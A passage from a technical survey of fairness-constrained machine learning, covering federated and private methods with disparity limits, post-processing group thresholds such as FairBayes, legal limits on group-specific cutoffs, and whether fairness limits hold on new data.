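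The difference between pooled and local disparity may also help to explain why PUFFLE misses its target. A client that has both groups adjusts λ according to its own batches, but the user measures the final disparity across all clients. In the example with two banks, both would measure a disparity of zero and leave λ at zero, and the overall disparity would stay at 0.48. Conversely, if one client favours men and another favours women by the same amount, the pooled disparity may already be zero while both clients are still reducing their own. Corbucci and colleagues acknowledge that PUFFLE cannot handle clients with opposite biases.

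### Multipliers on pooled measurements

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, had already combined federated training and differential privacy with a user-set limit on how far each group's figure may be from the overall figure. Corbucci and colleagues nevertheless mark this method, FPFL, as having no fairness target in their comparison of earlier work.

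FPFL's clients send the server their gradients and the totals needed to compute each group's statistic. A cryptographic protocol reveals only the sum over all the clients in the round, with noise added. The server uses this sum to compute the gap between groups, raises a multiplier if the gap exceeds the tolerance, and updates the model. As in the augmented Lagrangian, a quadratic term also penalizes the gap. The multiplier term and the quadratic term both switch off once the gap is within the tolerance, so neither pushes the gap lower.

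Because the server works with pooled totals, FPFL controls the overall gap directly, which PUFFLE's clients do not. But FPFL needs more communication, because its clients can take only one step before they report back, while PUFFLE's clients can take several.

On Adult, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues limited the gap in false negative rates, the shares of high earners the model misses. On a set of handwritten digits, they limited the gap in accuracy between three writing styles, including black pen and white chalk. They did not test a limit on approval rates. The private runs used an ε of 2.

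| Task | Training | Tolerance | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Central, not private | 0.02 | 0.005 | 85.6% |
| Adult | Federated, not private | 0.02 | 0.036 | 85.5% |
| Adult | Federated, private | 0.02 | 0.001 | 85.1% |
| Digits | Federated, not private | 0.04 | 0.047 | 95.0% |
| Digits | Federated, private | 0.04 | 0.015 | 9.3% |
| Digits, 1,000 times the users | Federated, private | 0.04 | 0.073 | 92.7% |

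On the Adult dataset, the private model's disparity was well below the limit, and the model was slightly more accurate than one trained with private federated learning and no limit, which had a disparity of 0.148. On the digit data, privacy noise overwhelmed the method and often reversed the direction of the correction. The resulting model was about as accurate as always guessing the same digit, and it met the limit only because it performed almost equally badly for every group.

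More users make the noise smaller relative to the signal. In the last row, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues calculated the noise as if there were 1,000 times as many users. Accuracy recovered, but the gap was still almost twice the tolerance.

### A private limit without federation

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, by a group that includes Yaghini, replaces FairDP-SGD's public dataset and fixed weight with a stated limit and multipliers. All the data are in one place. For each batch, the method, RaCO-DP, works as follows:

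1. For each combination of group and predicted class, add up the model's predicted probabilities, and add noise to each total.
2. Use the noisy totals to estimate the size of each group, which makes it possible to divide the disparity's gradient into one piece per person. Then clip these gradients and add noise, as in DP-SGD.
3. Compute the gaps between groups from the same noisy totals, and raise or lower the multipliers.

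Reusing the noisy totals causes no further privacy loss, since calculations on figures that are already private cannot reveal anything more about a person. The method is also fast. On Adult, one step took 0.064 milliseconds, compared with 0.037 for DP-SGD and 85 for an earlier private method with a fairness penalty.

On Adult, the trained models consistently met the requested disparity limits in their decisions, even though training used predicted probabilities. A larger image network trained on CelebA with an ε of 1 was about 90% accurate at a disparity of 0.10, compared with 95% without privacy. These results are more encouraging than PUFFLE's, but RaCO-DP's task is easier because it can draw batches from the whole dataset and adds noise once rather than at every client.

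The RaCO-DP experiments suggest that clipping can also keep a model from reaching its target. The researchers switched off the privacy noise and required a false negative rate of zero on Adult. With a maximum gradient length of 2 or less, the rate stayed above 0.6, and the model met the limit only when they allowed a length of at least 12.5. Clipping applies to the loss and disparity gradients together, so a larger multiplier can turn a person's gradient towards meeting the disparity limit but cannot lengthen it beyond the maximum. The test used an extreme limit and a simple model. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the obstacle was noise, so which of the two matters more probably depends on the number of people and the size of the model.

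### Federated limits since 2025

Some recent federated methods, including *pFedFair* (2025) and *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026), still use a fixed penalty weight. *FedPF* (2025) uses multipliers for its fairness constraints. Other methods address the problem of the two banks by letting the user set separate limits for the whole population and for each client. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) writes both kinds of limit into a linear program.

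*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also sets both kinds of limit and reports how closely its models met them. In the version that acts during training, each client combines a shared model with a local one. The server adjusts the multipliers for the overall limit, and each client adjusts those for its local limit. The next table gives test results for demographic parity, without differential privacy, with two clients on COMPAS and five on Adult. The local figures are for the client with the largest disparity.

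| Both limits | COMPAS, overall | COMPAS, local | Adult, overall | Adult, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

Loosening the limits raised the disparity, as expected, but the measured disparity often didn't match the limit. On COMPAS, every measured disparity was above its limit, while on Adult the overall disparity was well below the limit whenever the limit was above zero. As in Fairlearn, the limits apply to each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between groups can be up to twice the limit. That could explain a disparity of 0.072 under a limit of 0.04, but not one of 0.057 under a limit of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to limited sample size. COMPAS is the smaller dataset, which fits that explanation.

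Xue and Yu developed FDP-Fair, a method that handles federated data, differential privacy and a limit on demographic disparity together. They prove guarantees for privacy, disparity and accuracy, and divide the extra error into four parts: error from the basic difficulty of the task, error from making classification private, error from the disparity limit without privacy, and further error from enforcing that limit privately. Because of this last part, a lender that needs both protections cannot calculate the total loss of accuracy by measuring the loss from each separately and adding the two.

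## Setting the tolerance after training

Constrained training produces a model for one tolerance, δ, so a lender that changes δ usually has to retrain it. The lender could instead train the most accurate model possible, then adjust each group's approval threshold until the gap is within δ. If this post-processing works as well as constrained training, the lender has little need for multipliers or surrogates. For demographic disparity, the theory favours post-processing, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate and the lender is allowed to use an applicant's group in its decisions.

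### The most accurate classifier within a limit

Let η be the probability that an applicant will repay, given their features and group. An approval is a mistake with probability 1 − η and a rejection is a mistake with probability η, so approving an applicant instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η. If groups A and B make up shares p₁ and p₀ of N applicants, one more approval in group A also raises the disparity D by 1/(Np₁), and one more in group B lowers it by 1/(Np₀).

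Now put a price t on disparity and minimise the error rate plus tD. Counted in mistakes, an approval then costs 1 − 2η + t/p₁ in group A and 1 − 2η − t/p₀ in group B. The lender should approve whenever this cost is negative, which gives the thresholds

group A: η > 1/2 + t/(2p₁),

group B: η > 1/2 − t/(2p₀).

Zeng and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier within a tolerance has this form, where t is the smallest shift that brings the disparity down to δ. Their proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. A shorter argument also works. Suppose the thresholds give an error rate E and a disparity of exactly δ, and another classifier has an error rate E′ and a disparity D′ of at most δ. The thresholds minimise the error rate plus t times the disparity, so E + tδ ≤ E′ + tD′. Since D′ is no larger than δ,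 E is no larger than E′. The shift t is therefore the Lagrange multiplier for the disparity limit when the loss is the error rate.

Suppose group A makes up 60% of applicants, group B makes up 40%, and t is 0.06. The thresholds are

group A: 0.5 + 0.06/1.2 = 0.55,

group B: 0.5 − 0.06/0.8 = 0.425.

Group B's threshold moves further because the group is smaller, so each decision in it changes its approval rate by more. (One corollary in the paper omits the 2 below t, which would double both shifts.)

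### Why a tighter limit costs more

The lender now rejects people in group A whose chance of repaying is between 50% and 55%, and approves people in group B whose chance is between 42.5% and 50%. Each of these decisions is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, rejecting someone with a 53% chance of repaying raises the probability of a mistake from 47% to 53%.

Changing a decision adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes, which is close to 0 when η is near 50%, 0.10 at group A's new threshold and 0.15 at group B's. A changed decision in group B adds more expected mistakes but also narrows the gap 1.5 times as much, so at either threshold, reducing the disparity by one more percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. If these two losses differed, the lender could reach the same disparity with fewer mistakes by moving one threshold less and the other more.

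Suppose the unconstrained model approves 40% of group A and 28% of group B, and each one-point band of probability near the thresholds contains 0.56% of each group. Setting t to 0.06 then changes the approval rates to 37.2% for group A and 32.2% for group B, a disparity of 0.05.

| δ | t | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
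| 0.085 | 0.03 | 0.525 | 0.463 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.550 | 0.425 | 21 |
| 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.575 | 0.388 | 47 |

Each row narrows the gap by the same 3.5 percentage points, but the first step adds 5 mistakes, the next 16 and the last 26. The lender changes the closest decisions first, and has to overrule the model on clearer cases as δ shrinks.

Zeng and colleagues prove that this pattern is general: the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of δ. Choosing with equal probability between the best classifiers at two tolerances gives the average of their disparities and the average of their error rates, so the best classifier at the midpoint does at least as well. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) calculated the best possible accuracy for a simulated population as 78.2% at a δ of 0.3, 77.2% at 0.2, 75.5% at 0.1 and 73.5% at zero.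 In the simulated population of their 2024 paper, the decline was almost even, totaling 2.6 points from 0.3 to zero.

The same reasoning works when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A lender that would normally require an 80% chance of repayment might move to 85% for group A and 72.5% for group B. If many applicants share the same repayment probability, moving a threshold past them makes the disparity jump. The optimal rule in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) then randomizes the decision for people exactly on the threshold. With three or more groups, exact parity requires a separate shift for each group.

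### FairBayes

Zeng and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm, which they called FairBayes in 2022 and the fair plug-in rule in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Train any model to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, with no limit on disparity.
2. Set t to zero and measure D. Stop if its size is within δ.
3. Otherwise, try the t halfway along the range of possible shifts. Keep the upper half of the range if the disparity is still too large and the lower half if it is not.
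4. Repeat step 3 until the range is very narrow.

These steps assume that the model favours group A; if it favours group B, t is negative. The search works because D never rises as t increases. The search resembles OmniFair's search for a penalty weight, except that each trial only requires recounting approvals, not training a new model. On Adult, FairBayes took about 67 seconds to produce classifiers at 50 levels of disparity. A method that trains with a smoothed estimate of the disparity took 1,415 seconds for 10 settings, and adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict people's sex from the classifier's output, took 2,279.

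In their 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues also aimed for the same optimal classifier during training, by weighting mistakes differently in each group. The next table compares the disparity on test data for the two approaches, averaged over 50 random splits.

| Data | Requested δ | D, thresholds moved after training | D, costs changed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
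| | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| | 0.12 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| | 0.16 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| | 0.06 | 0.062 | 0.087 |
| | 0.12 | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| | 0.18 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| | 0.24 | 0.233 | 0.229 |

Moving the thresholds brought the average disparity within 0.007 of every requested level above zero, and within about 0.001 on law school records. When the requested level, δ, is zero, the average disparity is partly a result of averaging absolute values, since gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

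Individual runs varied much more on COMPAS, the smaller dataset. At a δ of 0.06, the standard deviation was 0.034, so a single model's disparity could easily be 0.03 or 0.10. FairBayes also targets δ without a margin, so many runs will land slightly above it.

The algorithm can reach the chosen level of disparity on the data at hand even if the model's probabilities are poor, because it only has to count approvals. But its thresholds are the most accurate choice only if the probabilities are right. If a model assigns a 55% chance of repayment to people in group A who repay 70% of the time, FairBayes will reject some of them because it treats them as borderline cases.

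Some post-processing methods apply several disparity limits at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) adjusts trained models to limits of 0.05 and 0.10 on more than one measure of disparity. The method meets these limits by design on the data used for the adjustment, or relaxes them as little as possible when it cannot meet them all.

### Training once for many tolerances

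FairBayes does not change the trained model, so the quality of every later trade-off depends on a model trained without regard to disparity. Three recent methods use training to prepare the model for later adjustment.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) starts from the accuracy a lender regains when it relaxes exact parity. In the example above, parity would put group A's threshold at about 0.586. A slight relaxation lowers this threshold, and the first people to regain approval are those just below 0.586, whom the lender was most wrong to reject. If more of the people between 0.5 and 0.586 are near the top of that range, a small relaxation regains more accuracy.

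Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, therefore trains a network to transform the features so that scores cluster in this way. The training objective combines the usual prediction loss with the distance between each score and the parity threshold, counted only for people whose decisions parity would change. Because the parity threshold depends on all the scores, the method recalculates it throughout training, using a smooth substitute for D. After training, the user chooses a disparity δ, and the method finds the thresholds with FairBayes' binary search. The user can change δ without retraining.

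Sakata and Fukuchi compared their method with four others by hypervolume, the area that a method's trade-off curve covers, measured from a reference point with low accuracy and high disparity. A larger hypervolume is better. EPO and FairBiNN limit disparity during training and need a new model for each setting. YOTO trains one network that takes the setting as an input. The table gives averages over five runs.

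| Data | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | Guidance to Fairest-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

The new method beat FairBayes and YOTO on all four datasets. It lost to FairBiNN on UTKFace and COMPAS, and narrowly to EPO on COMPAS. Its clearest gain over FairBayes was on CelebA, where the standard deviations were 0.005 and 0.026. Its gain over FairBayes on Adult was 0.016, less than half of either method's standard deviation. Both losses on COMPAS were smaller than the methods' standard deviations.

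Hypervolume depends mostly on a method's best points, so Sakata and Fukuchi also measured an inverted version from the opposite corner, which grows when some settings give poor results. Guidance to Fairest-Boundary had the best score on every dataset and FairBayes the second best, although they were almost level on Adult (0.251 and 0.253). Plain threshold-moving was thus more consistent than both in-training methods on every dataset. Neither measure shows how close the disparity came to the requested δ.

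Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, keep two complete sets of network weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for low disparity. For each training batch, the method does the following:

1. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1.
2. Form the network with weights (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.
3. Update both sets to reduce the prediction loss plus α times the gap in the groups' average predicted probabilities. A further term keeps the two sets of weights from becoming alike.

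Every α between 0 and 1 then gives a usable network on the line between the two sets. The user chooses α, which sets a position on the trade-off but doesn't fix the disparity. An α of 0.5 could give a disparity of 0.08 on one dataset and 0.02 on another. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 would have to measure D at many values of α on separate data and pick the most accurate network within the tolerance, but wouldn't have to train again.

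In most of their comparisons on census data and CelebA, the resulting trade-offs matched those of separately trained networks, of which Han and colleagues trained 20 for each curve. The method uses twice the memory of a single model and took 36% longer to train on average. On census employment data it took 4.25 seconds, compared with 3.53 for one ordinary model, so training 100 ordinary models would take about 353 seconds. (The paper's text swaps the two times and gives 3.53 and 425 seconds.)

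Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, apply the idea to recommender systems, which represent each user as a list of numbers and rank products or films for that user. Their method, Cofair, trains one shared layer and a small extra module for each of several fairness levels. A second network predicts an attribute, such as the user's sex, from the list, and training alters the numbers to make this harder. Training also penalises any increase in how easily the network can predict a user's attribute at the next higher fairness level.

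After training, the operator picks one of Cofair's levels from a fixed list and cannot request a specific disparity. Chen and his co-authors prove that the disparity is at most the best score the guessing network can reach. As stated, this bound rules nothing out, because a network that ignores its input already scores 1, and the disparity cannot exceed 1. Their proof supports a more useful bound of that best score minus 1. An operator would still have to measure the disparity at each level to know whether any of them meets a given δ.

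### The dispute over which stage works better

Many researchers regard post-processing as the weaker option. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that methods applied during training typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because they optimise both together.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) make a theoretical case for this view in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They studied equalised odds, which compares the groups separately among people who repay and people who default. They showed that correcting a predictor after training can give a result far worse than the best one available, and concluded that the requirement has to be part of training.

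Suppose, for example, that two groups are equally large, half of each would repay, and a model can use only one of two yes-or-no features. The first feature predicts repayment correctly for 90% of group A but is no better than a coin toss for group B. The second is right for 65% of people in both groups. Unconstrained training picks the first, which is right 70% of the time. Post-processing cannot make its predictions informative for group B, so it has to make them uninformative for group A as well to equalise the odds. Accuracy then falls to 50%. Training with the limit in place would pick the second feature and be right 65% of the time.

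The problem in this example arises because the model discarded the second feature before the correction began. A model that used both features and gave accurate probabilities would avoid it, since Zeng and colleagues show that group thresholds on accurate probabilities are optimal for equalised odds too. Woodworth and colleagues also note an earlier result that the ideal predictor of probabilities can be corrected without loss. Under demographic parity, the model in the example needs no correction if the first feature is favourable for half of each group, because it then approves both groups at the same rate. Sakata and Fukuchi suspect that post-processing has similar limits under other fairness measures, but for demographic disparity such limits would have to come from an incomplete or inaccurate model.

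In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether real models are good enough for post-processing to match methods that act earlier. They trained more than 11,000 models for 11 prediction tasks on six datasets and compared the trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in error rates. In every case, post-processing the single most accurate model matched the best available trade-offs.

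Cruz and Hardt argue that two flaws distorted earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better only because its model was better. They had also compared methods that allowed different amounts of disparity. Post-processing at exact equality will look less accurate than constrained training that allows a gap of 0.05, even if both would be equally accurate at 0.05.

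This is the largest comparison of the stages discussed here, and it gives a lender good reason to try post-processing first. But it concerns error rates, so a lender that limits D cannot assume the same result. For D, the theory and the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the stage at which a method acts matters little, once each method aims at the same optimal classifier. In their simulations, the versions that changed the data, the training costs and the thresholds were within 0.1 percentage points of each other in accuracy at every tolerance.

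Later experiments have been less favourable to post-processing. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that on Adult, a post-processed model was 80.3% accurate and the paper's own in-training method 83.3%, with similar gaps in equalised odds (2.1 and 2.3 percentage points). The gaps are close enough to compare the accuracies fairly, but this is one setting on one dataset. In Sakata and Fukuchi's results for D, FairBayes beat both in-training methods by hypervolume on Adult, lost to both on UTKFace and COMPAS, and finished between them on CelebA.

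The answer also depends on whether the lender needs the model's scores or only its decisions. *ABCFair* (2024) evaluated methods on both. A post-processing method called Error Parity and the exponentiated-gradient method both performed much worse when judged on scores, because neither takes scores into account when it optimises. A lender can ignore this unless it uses the score to set interest rates as well as to approve or reject applicants.

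Combining fairness training with post-processing does not automatically help. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with a fairness method until the disparity fell below a level such as 0.10 or 0.05, then post-processed them. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. Guidance to Fairest-Boundary also combines training with threshold-moving, but its training prepares the scores for the thresholds instead of reducing disparity first.

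### Different thresholds as disparate treatment

To apply a separate threshold to each group, the lender has to know which group an applicant belongs to. If A is men and B is women, the lender in the example rejects a man with a 52% chance of repaying and approves a woman with a 45% chance. American law calls treating someone differently because of a protected trait disparate treatment, and here the decision rule itself sets a different threshold for each sex.

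Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as such a test, an employer cannot set different thresholds for men and women, even to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender that used the thresholds above would also face serious legal risk.

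Supporters of group thresholds can reply that a single threshold is not neutral if the score is less accurate for one group, or if past discrimination has lowered that group's recorded outcomes. Separate thresholds can correct for this, using numbers that an auditor can check. This is a reasonable argument about what fairness requires, but the ban on different cutoff scores applies even when they are meant to correct unfairness.

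Privacy law can also be an obstacle. Zeng and colleagues note that European data protection rules restrict the collection of sensitive information, and that both pre-processing and post-processing may conflict with some regulations. A lender may not have the sensitive attribute when an application arrives.

Constrained training avoids the objection only if the finished model does not use group membership. Zeng and colleagues' in-training method fits a separate classifier for each group, so, like FairBayes, it needs group membership for every decision. You Only Debias Once needs group membership for training, but its networks can make decisions without it.

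### Post-processing without the attribute

A lender can also post-process a model without asking for an applicant's group, by estimating the group from the other features. Let q be the estimated probability that an applicant belongs to group A, given those features. The probability of repaying, η, now also depends on the features alone. Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate rule within a tolerance is then to approve if

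η > 1/2 + (t/2) × (q/p₁ − (1 − q)/p₀).

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and a t of 0.06, the threshold depends on q as follows:

| Estimated probability of being in group A | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.550 |
| 90% | 0.538 |
| 60% | 0.500 |
| 20% | 0.450 |
| 0% | 0.425 |

When the features reveal the group completely, the thresholds are the same as before. When they reveal nothing about the group, q is 0.6 for everyone and the threshold stays at 0.5, so the rule cannot change the disparity. In between, the rule usually needs a larger t to reach the same δ, and loses more accuracy. It can also harm people it is meant to help, because a woman whose job and credit history resemble those of most male applicants faces the higher threshold.

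*Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) describes an equivalent rule that starts from the unconstrained decisions. Each applicant's bias score is the amount by which reversing the decision would narrow the gap, divided by the model's confidence in the decision. The lender reverses every decision whose score is above a cutoff. For an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying and a q of 90%, the effect on the gap is 0.9/0.6 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.25, the confidence is 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04, and the score is about 31. A t of 0.06 corresponds to a cutoff of 1/0.06, or about 17, so the lender reverses this approval. If the chance of repaying were 56%, the score would be about 10 and the approval would stand.

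The user sets the limit δ, and the algorithm finds the cutoff. Chen, Klochkov and Liu report that this method did better than in-training methods on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, and was competitive with post-processing methods that do use the demographic attribute. When the limit is on equalised odds, each applicant has two bias scores, and the rule combines them.

*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) presents a method that also works without the attribute at decision time and is designed to change as few of the original decisions as possible. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) covers predictions of an amount, such as a credit limit. Its method divides the range of amounts into a grid and lets the user cap, for each group, how far the share of the group's predictions at any amount on the grid may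 differ from the share for all applicants. Once the lender has models of the amount and of group membership, the adjustment needs only applicants' features, so the lender can run it on new applications as they arrive, without waiting to see who repays.

All of these methods need some group membership data to estimate q, although applicants are never asked for it. They avoid the most direct form of disparate treatment, because two applicants with identical features get the same decision whatever their sex or race. Like constrained training, they are still open to the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to deliberately altering racial balance.

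## Whether the limit holds for new people

A lender that trains a model to a tolerance of 0.05 wants the limit to hold for future applicants, but the disparity among them can differ from the disparity in the training data. Training fits the limit to one sample, so the model may comply there and exceed the limit elsewhere. A separate test set avoids that problem, but it is also a sample, so it gives only an estimate of the true disparity. The population can also change after the test. More data helps with the first two problems but not with a change in the population.

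### Sampling error in a measured disparity

Suppose a lender tests a finished model on 500 new people from each group, and the model approves 30% of group A and 25% of group B. The measured D is 0.05. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.25 × 0.75/500) ≈ 0.028.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from −0.005 to 0.105. The result is therefore consistent with both no disparity and a disparity of 0.10, twice the tolerance.

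The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,000 people per group, and even then the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07.

The smaller group contributes most of the error. With 9,500 people from group A and 500 from group B, the standard error is 0.020, and adding more people from group A could not bring it below 0.019. A lender that wants a better estimate has to test more people from group B.

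Intersections of groups are smaller still. Dividing group B's 500 people evenly by sex and into three age bands leaves about 83 in each cell, and an approval rate of 25% in one cell has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Comparing many small groups also exaggerates the largest gap. If ten groups of 100 people all have a true approval rate of 25%, the highest measured rate will exceed the lowest by about 13 points on average, so a model with no disparity would appear to break a tolerance of 0.05. Pooling several months of applications helps, provided the applicants have not changed in the meantime. American agencies can do this when an employer's numbers are small.

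### Why meeting the limit in training is not enough

Constrained training usually produces a model whose disparity in the training sample equals the limit, δ. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, under standard conditions, such a model meets the limit in the whole population only about half the time. Its true disparity is δ plus an error that is about equally likely to be positive or negative. A larger sample makes the error smaller, but the model still exceeds the limit about half the time.

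A model is less likely to meet all of its limits when several are active. If their errors are independent, the chance of meeting them all is one in four with two limits and about 3% with five.

The proof assumes a single best model, smooth functions and a sample that is large compared with the number of parameters. A large neural network can do worse, because it can meet the limit by fitting chance patterns in the training data. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, give an example from pruning, which removes most of a network's connections to make it smaller. Pruning can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others, so they required that no group's loss of accuracy exceed the overall loss by more than a tolerance. They used a surrogate only to update the model, as in the proxy-Lagrangian. The table gives the largest excess for any group, in percentage points,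 averaged over five runs.

| Data and groups | Tolerance | Training | Test | Test, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, race | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| UTKFace, race and sex, 90% pruned | 3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| UTKFace, race and sex, 92.5% pruned | 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes of image | 2 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

On average, every model met its limit in training. On CIFAR-100, where each class counted as a group, the limit made almost no difference on test images. The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 64.8% of the test images. With so few training errors, its accuracy could hardly differ between groups in training.

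Part of the 13.8 is probably measurement error, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If the pruned and original networks differed on 16% of the images, with one right and the other wrong, each class's change in accuracy would have a standard error of four points. The largest error among the 100 classes would average about ten points. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that every method they tried, including their own, can fail on unseen data.

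A limit on D may hold better for new people than a limit on accuracy. A network that memorises the training outcomes is equally accurate for every group, but its D is still the difference between the groups' outcome rates, so it cannot meet a limit on D by memorising. Some other limits and methods still fail on new data, including the penalised network in Kliachkin and colleagues' benchmark and some of PUFFLE's models.

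### Training to a stricter limit

A lender that wants better odds than one half can leave a safety margin, meaning that it trains to a limit stricter than δ. For one limit, the condition is

measured D + z × (standard error of D) ≤ δ,

where z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of compliance. The table applies this to a tolerance of 0.05 with approval rates of about 30% and 25%. The last column gives the cost in the lender's threshold example, where a limit of 0.05 without a margin added 21 mistakes per 10,000 applicants.

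| People per group | Standard error | Limit to train to | Extra mistakes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 37 |
| 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 32 |
| 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.043 | 26 |

With 500 people per group, the margin takes up almost all of the tolerance and nearly triples the loss in accuracy. With 200 per group, the margin would be 0.073, and no limit above zero would be strict enough.

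Adding the standard error directly makes training harder because the limit generally becomes non-convex, even if it was convex before. Xue and colleagues get nearly the same margin by requiring the limit to hold for the training data and for every reweighting of the data within a certain distance of equal weights. If giving some applicants slightly more weight would push the disparity above δ, training has to change the model. The permitted distance depends only on the sample size and the user's desired chance of compliance.

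Xue and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on Adult, at tolerances on D from 0.01 to 0.05. They treated the full dataset as the population and drew 100 training samples from it. Ordinary constrained training met the limit in about half of the runs. With the margin, the share of runs that met the limit matched the requested 60%, 75%, 90% or 95%. Going from no margin to a margin set for 95% raised the error rate by about 2%. When there are several limits, they suggest training once without margins, then adding margins only to the limits that turn out to be active.

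### How much data the theory requires

A margin based on the standard error assumes that the sample is large for the model. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, prove a more general result. With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen model exceeds the limit in the population by no more than ε, and its loss is no more than ε above that of the best model within the limit, provided that the number of cases is at least

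N = C(d + log(1/α))/ε².

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. For a linear classifier, d is the number of features plus one. The same formula applies to training without a limit, so Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning in this sense.

The result allows the model to exceed the limit by ε, so a lender that wants a true disparity of at most 0.05 must train to a limit of 0.05 − ε. Leaving C aside, with ten features and α = 0.05, the formula gives 35,000 cases for ε = 0.02 and 140,000 for ε = 0.01. A family of models with d = 1,000 would need 2.5 million cases for ε = 0.02. These figures show how the requirement grows, but a lender cannot use them to choose a sample size because the proof does not give the value of C.

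The theorem covers limits on averages. D can be written as an average by weighting each approval in group A by one divided by A's share of the population, and each approval in group B by minus one divided by B's share. Chamon and Ribeiro's second theorem covers training with multipliers, but it requires a convex limit, so it can apply to a convex surrogate but not to the approvals themselves. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses the same definition of constrained learning.

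### Setting the multipliers on separate data

The formula suggests a way to reduce the amount of data a flexible model needs. A lender with one limit needs only one multiplier, even if its network has thousands of parameters. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) therefore split the data in two. They update the model's parameters on the first part, using a surrogate for the disparity, and update the multipliers on the second part, using the true disparity. If the model meets the limit only because of chance patterns in the first part, the disparity on the second part will still be too high and the multiplier will rise.

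Woodworth and colleagues had earlier used a similar method for equalised odds, fitting a predictor on one part of the data and a simple correction on the other. A lender gets the same benefit by choosing FairBayes' single threshold shift on separate data.

Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the disparity on the second part and the disparity in the population. The bound depends on the number of limits and the size of the second part, but not on the model's complexity. It is loose. For one limit on D, two equal groups and 10,000 cases in the second part, the bound is about 0.10 at 95% confidence, although the standard error would be only about 0.01. The proof also covers slower algorithms than the ones they used in their experiments.

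The experiments compared the split with ordinary training in which both players used all the data. The next table gives test results averaged over 100 runs. The excess is the largest amount by which a model exceeded any of its limits.

| Data and limited quantity | Excess, all data for both | Excess, split data | Error, all data for both | Error, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, approval rates | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
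| COMPAS, true positive rates | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| Communities and Crime, false positive rates | 0.022 | None | 17.3% | 19.9% |
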